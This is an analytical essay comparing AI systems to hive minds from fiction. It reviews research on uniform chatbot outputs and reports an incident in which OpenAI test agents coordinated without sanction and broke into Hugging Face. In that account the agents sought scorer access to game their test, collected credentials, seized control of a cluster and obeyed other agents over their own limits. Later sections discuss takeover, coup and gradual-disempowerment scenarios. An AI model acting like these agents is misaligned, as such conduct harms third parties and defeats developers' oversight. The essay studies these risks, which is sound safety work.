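Coulter is right that an organisation can pursue an aim that few of its staff share, so a common goal does not require uniform thought. But his own criteria count against the rest of the comparison. He denies that a civilisation is a superorganism, because its people can live away from it, deal with outsiders and do different kinds of work. All of that is also true of employees, who can look for another job, unlike ants, which cannot live long without their colony. Legislatures can also rewrite company law, a remedy that is easy to overlook if we think of corporations as a species.

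Coulter ends by describing students at a university bus stop, bent over their phones, who already look like cyborgs to him. The phones are not implants, but he notes that people panic when they lose one. He concedes that nobody fully controls what the students see. Direct links between brains are much cruder than phones. Matthews describes an experiment in which one person's brain signals travelled over the internet and made another person see flashes of light. He expects hacking and coercion to become serious threats as the technology improves, and he fears that a few companies could dominate it.

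### *Pluribus* and the contented hive

The drones in *Star Trek* show no sign of happiness, so it is hard to tell whether viewers object to the Collective's control or to the misery. The television series *Pluribus*, which Vince Gilligan created for Apple TV in 2025, separates the two. A virus, made from instructions in a radio signal from space, joins nearly all of humanity in one peaceful and contented mind. Only 13 people are immune. One of them, the novelist Carol Sturka (played by Rhea Seehorn), wants to undo the joining. The joined people share one another's memories, apparently cannot lie, and bring the immune whatever they ask for, even a hand grenade.

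Many viewers took *Pluribus* for a story about AI. A writer for TechRadar saw the hive as an endlessly agreeable chatbot, and recalled hundreds of emails from readers who had struggled to cope when ChatGPT went down. James Poniewozik of the *New York Times* saw a parallel with AI's promise of plenty if all human intelligence is merged into one obliging mind. But Gizmodo's *‘Pluribus’ May Not Be About AI, But Vince Gilligan Hates It Regardless* reports that Gilligan wrote the show before ChatGPT became prominent, though he is happy for viewers to make the connection. He has called AI "the world's most expensive and energy-intensive plagiarism machine", according to The A.V. Club's *Vince Gilligan includes "This show was made by humans" disclaimer*. The AI reading was still popular in August 2026, when Esquire Singapore (2026) returned to it.

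A comparison can be apt even if the author never intended it. Language models draw on the writing of a great many people, and they often try to please. But training a model on someone's novels doesn't change the novelist, while the virus in *Pluribus* ends her separate existence. *The End of the 'I'* (Gerlsbeck Premet, 2026) makes a similar distinction about the show's title, which comes from the American motto "out of many, one". The motto referred to thirteen colonies forming a nation, but in the show the many become a new form of human existence.

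Is collective control still bad if everyone under it is happy? Seehorn doubts that the hive's members are happy. In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2025), she said that nobody in the hive will ever do something surprising that makes you laugh, and that she couldn't imagine such contentment being the same as happiness.

If the members really are happy, though, anyone who thinks that only well-being matters has a serious case for the hive, which has ended war, crime and loneliness. One objection is that nobody agreed to join, and more than 886 million people died in the process. The survivors' later approval cannot make up for this, because the virus produced that approval. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and expected them to refuse. When Felipe De Brigard later asked people to imagine that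 they were already plugged in, many chose to stay. People inside a hive may likewise approve of it partly because they prefer whatever they already have.

Late in the first season a Peruvian teenager, Kusimayu, joins willingly, which is much closer to consent. But almost everyone she knows has already joined, so refusing would mean living as an outsider among people who share a single mind. She also cannot leave later, because there would be no separate Kusimayu to make that choice. Carol refuses to join. The hive needs stem cells to convert an immune person and will not take them from her body without permission, so it starts working with eggs she froze years earlier. It is still trying to convert her against her will, even though it respects her refusal of the medical procedure.

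The other objection is that minds that think alike can share a mistake. The hive will not kill even a plant, so it lives partly on protein from human corpses and faces starvation within about ten years. Among billions of separate people, somebody would harvest the corn. The hive's contentment does not correct a shared error, and it removes a reason to look for one. Agreement among copies of one AI model does not correct a shared error either.

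### Do language models all give the same answers?

More than a billion people use AI, and if a few models give all of them much the same suggestions, human expression could become more uniform. This is a milder worry than the Borg, since no chatbot joins minds, and it can be measured. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the suggestions are alike in *Artificial Hivemind*.

The researchers collected 26,070 open-ended queries from logs of real conversations with chatbots and chose 100 for the main test. These included requests for a metaphor about time and a motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help. They tested more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each query 50 times, at settings that allowed a lot of randomness in its choice of words.

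To compare the answers, the researchers used a program that turns a text into an "embedding", a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two answers with embeddings **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos *θ* = **a** · **b** / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The similarity score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and the researchers averaged their scores. For a single model answering a single query, the average exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

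Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3 and a version of GPT-4o, from rival Chinese and American companies, both advertised phone cases with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced identical mottos. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each query and picked out the 50 most alike. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if each model had an entirely distinct style.

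The causes are uncertain. The companies may use overlapping data, or train on text that other companies' models wrote. The automatic scoring used in training may also contribute. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a sample, and found that scoring programs matched the human ratings less well when the answers were about equally good. A model trained on such scores could learn to favour one answer where people would have liked several.

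In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these figures look more dramatic than they are. *Artificial Hivemind* compared them with figures for pairs of answers to different queries, which share neither topic nor format. Two answers to the same query will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. So Schaeffer and colleagues used the original data to measure the similarity between answers that gave different ideas in response to the same query, such as time as a river and time as a thief.

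| Pairs of answers | Typical similarity |
|---|---|
| Different queries | about 0.11 |
| Same query, different ideas | 0.70 to 0.72 |
| Same query, different models | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| Same query, same model | above 0.8 in 79% of cases |

Much of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question, though the models' shared writing style may account for part of it. An effect still remains, since 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, while Jiang and colleagues' pairs did so two to three times as often. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its comparison was not a matched baseline.

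It is also unclear whether people would give more varied answers. In the original team's data, 90% of the answers about time that Schaeffer and colleagues could examine compared it to a river. But that metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, and people might choose it nearly as often; neither team measured how often they would. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing, but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected that AI had written most of them. If they were right, people were submitting AI's answers as their own, which may be a stronger reason to worry about uniformity than any other result in either paper.

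The repetition persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them more recent, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. Rewording the request helps somewhat. When they asked for a metaphor from a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

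### People who write with AI

A model's repetitive suggestions matter only if people adopt them. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the AI-assisted stories more creative, and weaker writers gained the most, but the AI-assisted stories were also more alike. Barrett Anderson and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with a different creativity aid and found that ideas from different ChatGPT users were more alike, so the effect does not come from just any kind of help.

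Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write essays alone, with a model trained to follow instructions, or with an earlier model without that training. Only the instruction-trained model made the essays more similar. The similarity came mainly from the model's sentences, and what people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before. A 2025 experiment by Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues is more worrying because the change had a direction. When Indians and Americans wrote about cultural topics with AI suggestions, the Indians' writing moved towards American style. That is the closest of these results to assimilation, in which the Borg make other cultures adapt to their own.

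In the largest of these studies, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after looking at other people's ideas, sometimes with ChatGPT's mixed in. Heavy exposure to the AI ideas instead made the group's ideas more varied, though individual ideas were no more creative. The results may differ because of how people used the model. Here they saw its ideas alongside human ones, whereas in the essay experiment the model wrote part of the text. AI seems to reduce variety mostly when people let it do the writing.

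### Optional for each person, hard for everyone to avoid

People who write with AI have little in common with Borg drones. They do not share memories, although they all draw on the model's training text. A student and an advertiser who use the same chatbot have no common goal. Similar writing is also weak evidence that people think alike, since two job applicants may both let a model call them "passionate about innovation" without either believing it. And using AI is voluntary, since anyone can choose to write without it.

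The reply to this last point is that a tool can be optional for each person and still be hard for a society to avoid. Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better with AI while the stories as a whole become less varied. Suppose each of *N* writers gains *b* from using the tool, and each use costs every writer a small amount *e* in lost variety. A writer who thinks only of their own interests will use it whenever *b* is greater than *e*. If everyone does, each ends up with

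*b* − *Ne*.

If 1,000 writers use the tool, and each writer's use gains that writer 10 but takes 0.05 from every writer, including themselves, each ends up 40 worse off than if nobody had used it. Yet no writer gains by stopping alone, because they would lose 10 and get back only 0.05.

Those numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured *e*, which could be small enough that everyone still gains. But the argument shows that a society could drift into uniformity without anyone forcing it. Social pressure can add to the effect. No law requires a smartphone, but life without one becomes awkward once employers and banks assume everyone has one. Kusimayu's choice in *Pluribus* is an extreme case of this pressure.

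Competition between AI companies keeps any one of them from deciding what everyone reads, but expression could still converge because rival companies' models already resemble one another. In *Star Trek*, cutting a drone's link can give it back a mind of its own. The same remedy would do little here, since one writer who gives up AI barely changes the overall variety. A company can do much more because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, it can build requests for originality into its product without its users having to do anything.

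## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to. Within days people were comparing the event with Skynet. The comparison with the Borg was less direct, through talk of a "swarm" and a "collective". Outside investigators later read or scanned about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, so we can check these descriptions against an unusually full account.

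### What the agents did

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone, and had to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to do that way. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was one of these left a request for ideas where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages.

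Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board by 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though the company could redact non-public information.

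The agents on the board could already produce the correct flags, but they had read a paper about the test and expected the scorer to check also whether they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 were also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), which compares the published accounts, Hugging Face concluded instead from its own evidence that the agents wanted to steal answers.

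The agents were wrong about the scorer. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

### "Skynet Day"

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Five days later, the Associated Press article *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi* (2026) reported that 22 July, the day the news sank in, had been nicknamed "Skynet Day". It added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". It also mentioned the alien queen that learns to use a lift in *Aliens*, the velociraptors that open a door in *Jurassic Park*, and the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

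Most of these comparisons involve a single creature or machine that is cleverer than people thought. That matched what the public knew in July. The Associated Press headline referred to one "rogue agent", and the count of 1,200 came out only on 26 August. Even Cotra began the investigation wrongly assuming that a few agents had broken out separately, or that one had created several helpers, as she recalls in Cotra (2026), *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

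The investigators found many separate agents and no sign that hostility to humanity motivated them, whereas Skynet has a single will, hates people and fights being switched off. They did not study whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs. When Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, one took the error message to mean the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another told the board that its access no longer worked. However, agents went on to gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters by 19 July, and the outside investigators did not examine that period.

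In the films, the remedy is to find the machine and destroy it. OpenAI did something similar by accident in early July, when it rebuilt an internal service and wiped the agents' earlier message board, which responders had not recognised as such. Agents had set up a new one by 8 July. OpenAI came closer to the films' remedy when it quarantined the weights of an internal research model, because about 95% of the agents involved were running on it. But the rest were running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company had already released to the public.

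### Swarm, collective or tribe

Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the attack "a canonical event for frontier AI". The agents sometimes used the words "swarm" and "collective", and journalists took up "swarm" after the August reports. In September, CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* (2026) compared such swarms to hordes of digital extras from *The Matrix*. The Borg also call themselves "The Collective", and a hive mind would explain how so many agents came to attack one target.

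The agents resembled the Borg most closely in their shared memory. They left notes and files on the board, and later agents continued the work. The agent that started the board handed its research to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. Unlike a Borg drone, though, an agent had to read what others had written, and could ignore it or disagree.

Many did disagree. OpenAI describes the swarm as "not a perfectly coherent intelligence" and quotes a complaint about agents that were blocking a shared queue and had ignored requests to pause. Some agents read the board and declined to join, one of them because the attack was "clearly unethical". Unlike Borg drones, the agents also discussed whether a plan was acceptable. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the idea as manipulation of a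 real person, and the first dropped it.

The agents probably behaved alike partly because of their weights, as with the copies of Claude that all fixed the same bug. Facing the same obstacles may also have contributed. The agent that started the board didn't know that other agents had begun exchanging messages by another route about five hours earlier. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

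The Borg analogy suggests cutting the links between agents. Better isolation, which OpenAI is building into its test environments, would have stopped the agents from pooling their work, but it would not have removed their tendency to look for one another. OpenAI believes this tendency grew out of training in which agents were supposed to collaborate.

Michael Morris (2026), who studies the psychology of groups, argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that the agents formed a tribe rather than a swarm. He uses "tribe" to mean a group with norms for working together, ideals that members make sacrifices for, and institutions that keep the community going over time. Ants and birds swarm by reacting to their neighbours, without a leader or a shared script.

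There is good evidence that the agents had norms. They posted HOLD, VETO and STOP to manage the things they shared. In one case, a shared file disappeared and the agent responsible for it then stopped responding. A teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections, put a backup in place and was thanked when the first agent came back. In another case, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. The agents also had roles. The newcomer that took over the founder's research sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 agents sampled had done work that traced back to it. But it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face, which other agents led, so the group had no single leader comparable to the Borg queen.

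Some details make the agents' sacrifices look less noble. Recruiters sought out agents that were running short of computing budget and pressed them to try risky experiments for everyone's benefit, reminding at least one that it had no score left to lose. One volunteer still had a very large budget but agreed because it reasoned that its own chances were already near zero. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting it, because the danger to its task was too great. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the motive analysis gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack. However, Wijk and colleagues also found that agents routinely shared discoveries with no benefit to their own tasks and did not seem to exploit the work of others.

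Morris's example of an institution is the identity badge, which he says the agents created "when impersonators started spoofing messages". But the impersonation that Wijk and colleagues document was accidental. An agent posted under another's name after a mix-up, and a different agent worried that someone might do it deliberately. Some agents then began signing messages with cryptographic keys so readers could confirm that the same agent had written each one. At least 19 agents posted keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages, under 1% of the roughly 63,000 on the board. One agent appears to have acted on a signature without checking it. Still, agents that found the board after 13 July adopted the practice, which is the kind of continuity Morris has in mind.

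Morris thinks a few compromised members of a swarm can lead all the others "off a cliff". If the agents were a tribe in his sense, they should have been harder to mislead. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. When another agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, the first carried on as if it now had permission. So although the agents had a tribe's customs, some were as easy to lead as members of a swarm.

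If the tribe reading is right, a developer should try to change the group's norms and whom its members obey. OpenAI is now training models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The veto on the email shows that one objection can stop a plan, but it was an exception, and most agents that expressed ethical doubts joined in anyway.

### What people read into the agents

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel went further than Morris. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) describes three successive "civilizations" inside OpenAI, compares two of the leading agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and writes that others became "giddy with excitement". In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that this makes the agents sound too human, and would rather read something like an air-crash report.

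The excitement Patel describes has a basis in the transcripts, where one agent's reasoning on finding the board began "OH MY GOD!" But a language model learns from human writing and can produce such words whether or not it feels anything. Although the transcripts are better evidence of what an agent did than of what it felt, the investigators had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. They warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Some of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly checking its own copies.

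The science writer Anil Ananthaswamy thinks the quarrel over wording shouldn't distract people from asking whether the agents could do things together that none could do alone. *Minsky’s Society of Mind & The OpenAI — Hugging Face Hack* (Ananthaswamy, 2026) begins with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1986 theory that a mind is a society of many small processes, none of which thinks, and that intelligence comes from the way they are joined. Ananthaswamy says he is not equating the agents with such a mind. He also describes termites a few millimetres long that build nests six or seven metres high.

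If this reading is right, the group should have had abilities its members lacked. Wijk and colleagues believe it did, and that even very long-lived agents of similar skill would probably not have reached some of its results alone. It is less clear how much of this came from organisation, because hundreds of agents also had far more computing power than one, and nobody has compared them with a single agent given the same total. The agents also differed in an essential way from the processes in Minsky's theory, which cannot think. Each agent could reason about the whole plan and refuse to take part, as some did.

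The lesson is to test groups of agents as well as individuals, because a safe result for one agent may not hold for a thousand. *The Society of Mind* offers no reason to expect a group's new abilities to be harmful. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cited the incident as a reason to find out what such agents would do if people deliberately gave them a problem worth solving.

### Mr. Meeseeks and the impossible task

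Some readers preferred a comparison with Mr. Meeseeks, from the cartoon *Rick and Morty*. A Meeseeks is a helper who appears at the press of a button, does one job and vanishes. When a man asks one to improve his golf and it fails, it summons another to help, and that one summons more. Existence is painful for them, so they grow desperate, fight among themselves and finally decide that killing the man would also solve the problem. A commenter on Cotra's essay similarly suggested that perhaps the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating with other agents helped.

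If this reading is right, trouble should have been concentrated among agents with hopeless tasks, and it was. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model, but those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) also reproduced the first step, in which agents that could not finish a task asked for help on a channel that nobody had assigned to them. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) likens the agents to people caught in a disaster, who often organise themselves and make some sacrifices to help strangers. That comparison also treats shared difficulty as the cause, and it explains the agents' helpfulness better than the comparison to Meeseeks does.

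But an impossible task was not enough by itself. If the authors' estimate is right, thousands of agents must have had one, but only about 1,200 used the board. OpenAI found that the agents driving the incident had done an exceptional amount of reasoning. Some agents' goals also broadened, and they stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. In the motive analysis, 66 of the 100 agents showed this broader interest, as instrumental convergence predicts.

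The obvious remedy is to stop setting impossible tasks and to give agents an acceptable way to give up. OpenAI now rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiments support this remedy, since their agents took forbidden shortcuts more often when the official route was blocked. The ability to stop matters more than the quality of the tests, because developers can fix their tests but customers will always ask for some things that can't be done.

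### A step towards takeover or a security failure

Logan Graham, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests for dangerous abilities, called the attack "the first true AI safety incident". *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack* (Leech and Fraser, 2026) describes it as the most severe example of misalignment so far. Cotra made the strongest claim, writing that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with a typical documented case from six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test so that it would pass.

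Cotra thinks that in about six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a lasting presence inside an AI company without its knowledge. They might then draw newer models into the group while the company handed them more and more of its work. If governments and armies had also come to depend on those systems, the agents might be able to seize power. One commenter listed robot coups, engineered diseases and nuclear weapons as possible means, and doubted that most of these would be available so soon, but Cotra does not expect a takeover within months.

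Cotra's "50%" measures changes in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, none of which has an agreed unit. Another jump of the same size might produce agents that aim to stay in place, or larger groups that still aim only to pass a test. The July agents showed little interest in keeping power for its own sake. But Cotra's scenario does not require that aim at the start, because control of the company would also help the agents get good scores.

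Others saw the attack mainly as a security failure. Haldar calls it "A Systems Problem More Than an Alignment Problem" in a subtitle, and the programmer Simon Willison calls it an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). There is plenty of evidence for this view. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI also concedes that its system for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

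*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) gives the security view a mathematical form. It models the agents as a large population in which each responds to what the rest are doing. In one of its theorems, setting a single feature of the environment to the right value ensures that no agent attacks, regardless of how quickly the agents discover things, how exposed they are to detection, or how much they care about the group. A developer could make the population safe without knowing these traits. But the guarantee applies only to the model, and OpenAI had tested its real environment and thought it secure before the attack.

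OpenAI blames both alignment and security, and one of its findings shows why they are hard to separate. When it gave the agents the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on the setting. But if, to use invented numbers, 2% of 50,000 agents would attack without those protections, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 10 of the 1,000 attackers. Even a few could matter, because in July one agent's request for help was enough to start the message board.

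## Loss of human control without a single ruler

Skynet rules alone once it has won, and the Borg would too if they absorbed everyone. But people could also lose control while many companies, governments and AI systems keep competing, or while a few people remain in charge of the machines.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a more important reason is that these systems cannot run without people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending amounts to about 70%. Companies have to pay workers and please customers whether or not their directors care about them.

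AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be little such work left. A firm that insists on human managers will then lose business to one that doesn't. People will also have less reason to train for jobs that may disappear, which speeds up the change. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages wouldn't prove that workers were safe.

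Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Suppose a government taxes output at 30%, and each $1 it spends on schools raises its citizens' output by $4. It gets back $1.20, so even a selfish government will build schools. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling adds only $1 to output, the government gets back $0.30 and will build schools only if it has reasons other than revenue. Some oil states already depend little on their citizens' taxes and tend to listen to citizens less. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd, but this check on government disappears if machines do their work.

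Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems write, spread and respond to most ideas, a harmful one could survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may fail to keep one another in check, because protecting human influence over one can reduce it over another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their spending power but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies can also use their profits to influence laws and public opinion. Two outcomes could follow without any AI system seeking power. In the milder one, people are comfortable but have little say in where society is going. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

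People can delegate work to AI without losing control. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the aims and the rules, and they become disempowered when they permanently lose that ability.

### Would everyone lose power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, raises several objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. One is that people would still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition among AI systems that anyone can copy may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments can tax whatever is left.

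Property mainly protects people who own a lot of it, which most people don't. It also depends on enforcement by the state, whose loyalty is itself in doubt. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, who were rich when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They did not starve, though, so their case resembles the milder outcome.

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. A few dozen people lead the top AI companies and the governments that matter most. With honest AI advisers, these leaders would see the danger coming, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans, even with the technical problem of alignment solved, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

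The central question is whether leaders really control their organisations. Shareholders can replace a chief executive who refuses to automate, and a president who slows down may fall behind a rival state. The two sides may also mean different things by "aligned". An AI system that does exactly what a company wants is aligned with the company, even if it helps the company do without people. I find Davidson's argument strongest for the few leaders it concerns, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

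Davidson also expects there to be time to respond, because the change would be gradual and people could study it as it happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) partly supports this. It predicts that people will compete first against teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later against AI agents working alone, so human workers should still have some bargaining power during the first stage. They would have to use it then, because a strike achieves little once the employer can replace everyone.

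Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Inventors may make a technology possible, but people decide whether to use it. The complaint is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss resistance and explain why competition might defeat it. But they don't estimate how strong that resistance would be, and a political fight over AI could start well before workers and voters lose their leverage. Their own figures also don't show that the process has begun, since labour's share of American GDP had stayed remarkably stable for over a century.

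### Coups with obedient AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could seize power with AI that works exactly as they intend. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse to cooperate. AI could replace them. A head of state might commission military systems that obey no one else. A developer might secretly train a model to serve one person, and the model could keep serving that person after governments and armies adopted it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and plan a takeover with capabilities nobody else could match.

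The Skynet story is a poor guide to preventing a coup, because people who fear a rebellious machine want one that always obeys, which is also what a usurper wants. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order, and want outsiders to check models for hidden loyalties. But such systems would have to judge which orders are illegitimate, and people with Skynet in mind will be reluctant to leave that judgment to a machine.

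Armies still consist mostly of people, so the danger is mainly in the future. A private company attempting a coup would also face a government that had far more force and could monitor the company, so a coup by someone already in office is more plausible than one by a chief executive.

### When nobody intends the outcome

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines harm that arises from interactions between AI systems. It distinguishes three kinds of failure based on the agents' goals and how people intend them to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that are supposed to compete may collude.

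To show the first kind, they trained two versions of GPT-3.5 on different rules for letting emergency vehicles through. One learned to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without the special training. Either rule works well if everybody follows it. The researchers chose rules that would clash, and a short message between the cars would have solved the problem, so the experiment shows that such failures can happen but not how likely they are. Hammond and colleagues expect them to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because more capable agents are better at pursuing aims that hurt others.

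Collusion doesn't require a message at all, as a standard argument in economics shows. Suppose two sellers' pricing programs can keep prices high and share a daily profit of 1. If one undercuts the other, it takes the whole profit today, but the other then cuts its price for good and neither earns anything afterwards. Let *δ* be the value of tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Keeping prices high is then worth

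½ + ½*δ* + ½*δ*² + … = 1 / (2(1 − *δ*)),

which is more than 1 whenever *δ* is greater than ½. Programs that change prices every minute wait only a minute for the next profit, so for them *δ* is close to 1. High prices can therefore last, although the calculation doesn't show that the programs will find them. Hammond and colleagues include the German petrol market among their real cases of algorithmic collusion.

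Both programs do what their owners want, but customers are worse off. This is why Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each system is not enough.

### General ability from many limited agents

Many discussions of AI safety concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, and most assume that one company will build it as one system. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, each with limited skills. For example, four agents might together write a financial report that none could write alone, with one finding company filings, another extracting the figures, a third analysing them, and a fourth assigning the work and assembling the results.

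Tomašev and colleagues expect this for an economic reason. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and connect them. General ability could then emerge gradually, without anybody deciding to build it. Testing any single agent would not reveal it. They propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. People might even be part of the patchwork, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

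Evidence since December 2025 has both weakened and strengthened the case for a patchwork. The paper cited evidence that most models could not complete three-hour software tasks, and METR has since found agents completing much longer ones. Single models may therefore become general before a patchwork does. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably more capable as a group than alone, although most were copies of one model rather than specialists.

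*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) proposes a safeguard that would confine agents to artificial markets, separate from the open internet and the real financial system, with people checking what comes out. Tomašev and colleagues say that agents will join the existing human economy by default. A company that isolates its agents gives up some profit, and the July attack showed that isolation can fail even when a developer believes it is secure.

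The scenarios differ in who makes the decisions and in how many independent powers remain:

| Scenario | Who decides | Centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| Skynet | An AI system | One |
| The Borg | A collective mind, part machine | One inside the Collective, with rivals outside |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Many |
| AI-enabled coup | A few people | One in the country concerned, perhaps several worldwide |
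| Multi-agent failures | Nobody in particular | Many |
| Patchwork AGI | Nobody in particular, or a coordinating AI agent | Many, which could merge into one |

Power can be spread across many centres without people controlling any of them. This spread may also make the loss of human control harder to notice. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event, so there would be no equivalent of the moment when Skynet becomes self-aware.

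### Will there be one centre or many?

The main argument for expecting a single centre of power is that a lead in AI could grow very quickly. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), the first project to build AGI will decide whom the AGI obeys. If that AGI soon produces a far more capable system, the project might automate most of the economy, disarm other powers and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a singleton, whether or not anyone had planned one. Whether this happens depends largely on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement lasts and how much the project needs outsiders, since other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips.

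Scale also favours concentration. Developers pay for training once and can then run millions of copies, so a large developer can spread the cost more widely than a small one. Agents can exchange information faster than human colleagues, and one coordinator might deal with all of them directly, which would let an organisation grow without layers of managers. Governments could also create a single centre by agreement. The Forethought note favours a coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares and a temporary charter, as the satellite organisation Intelsat once had.

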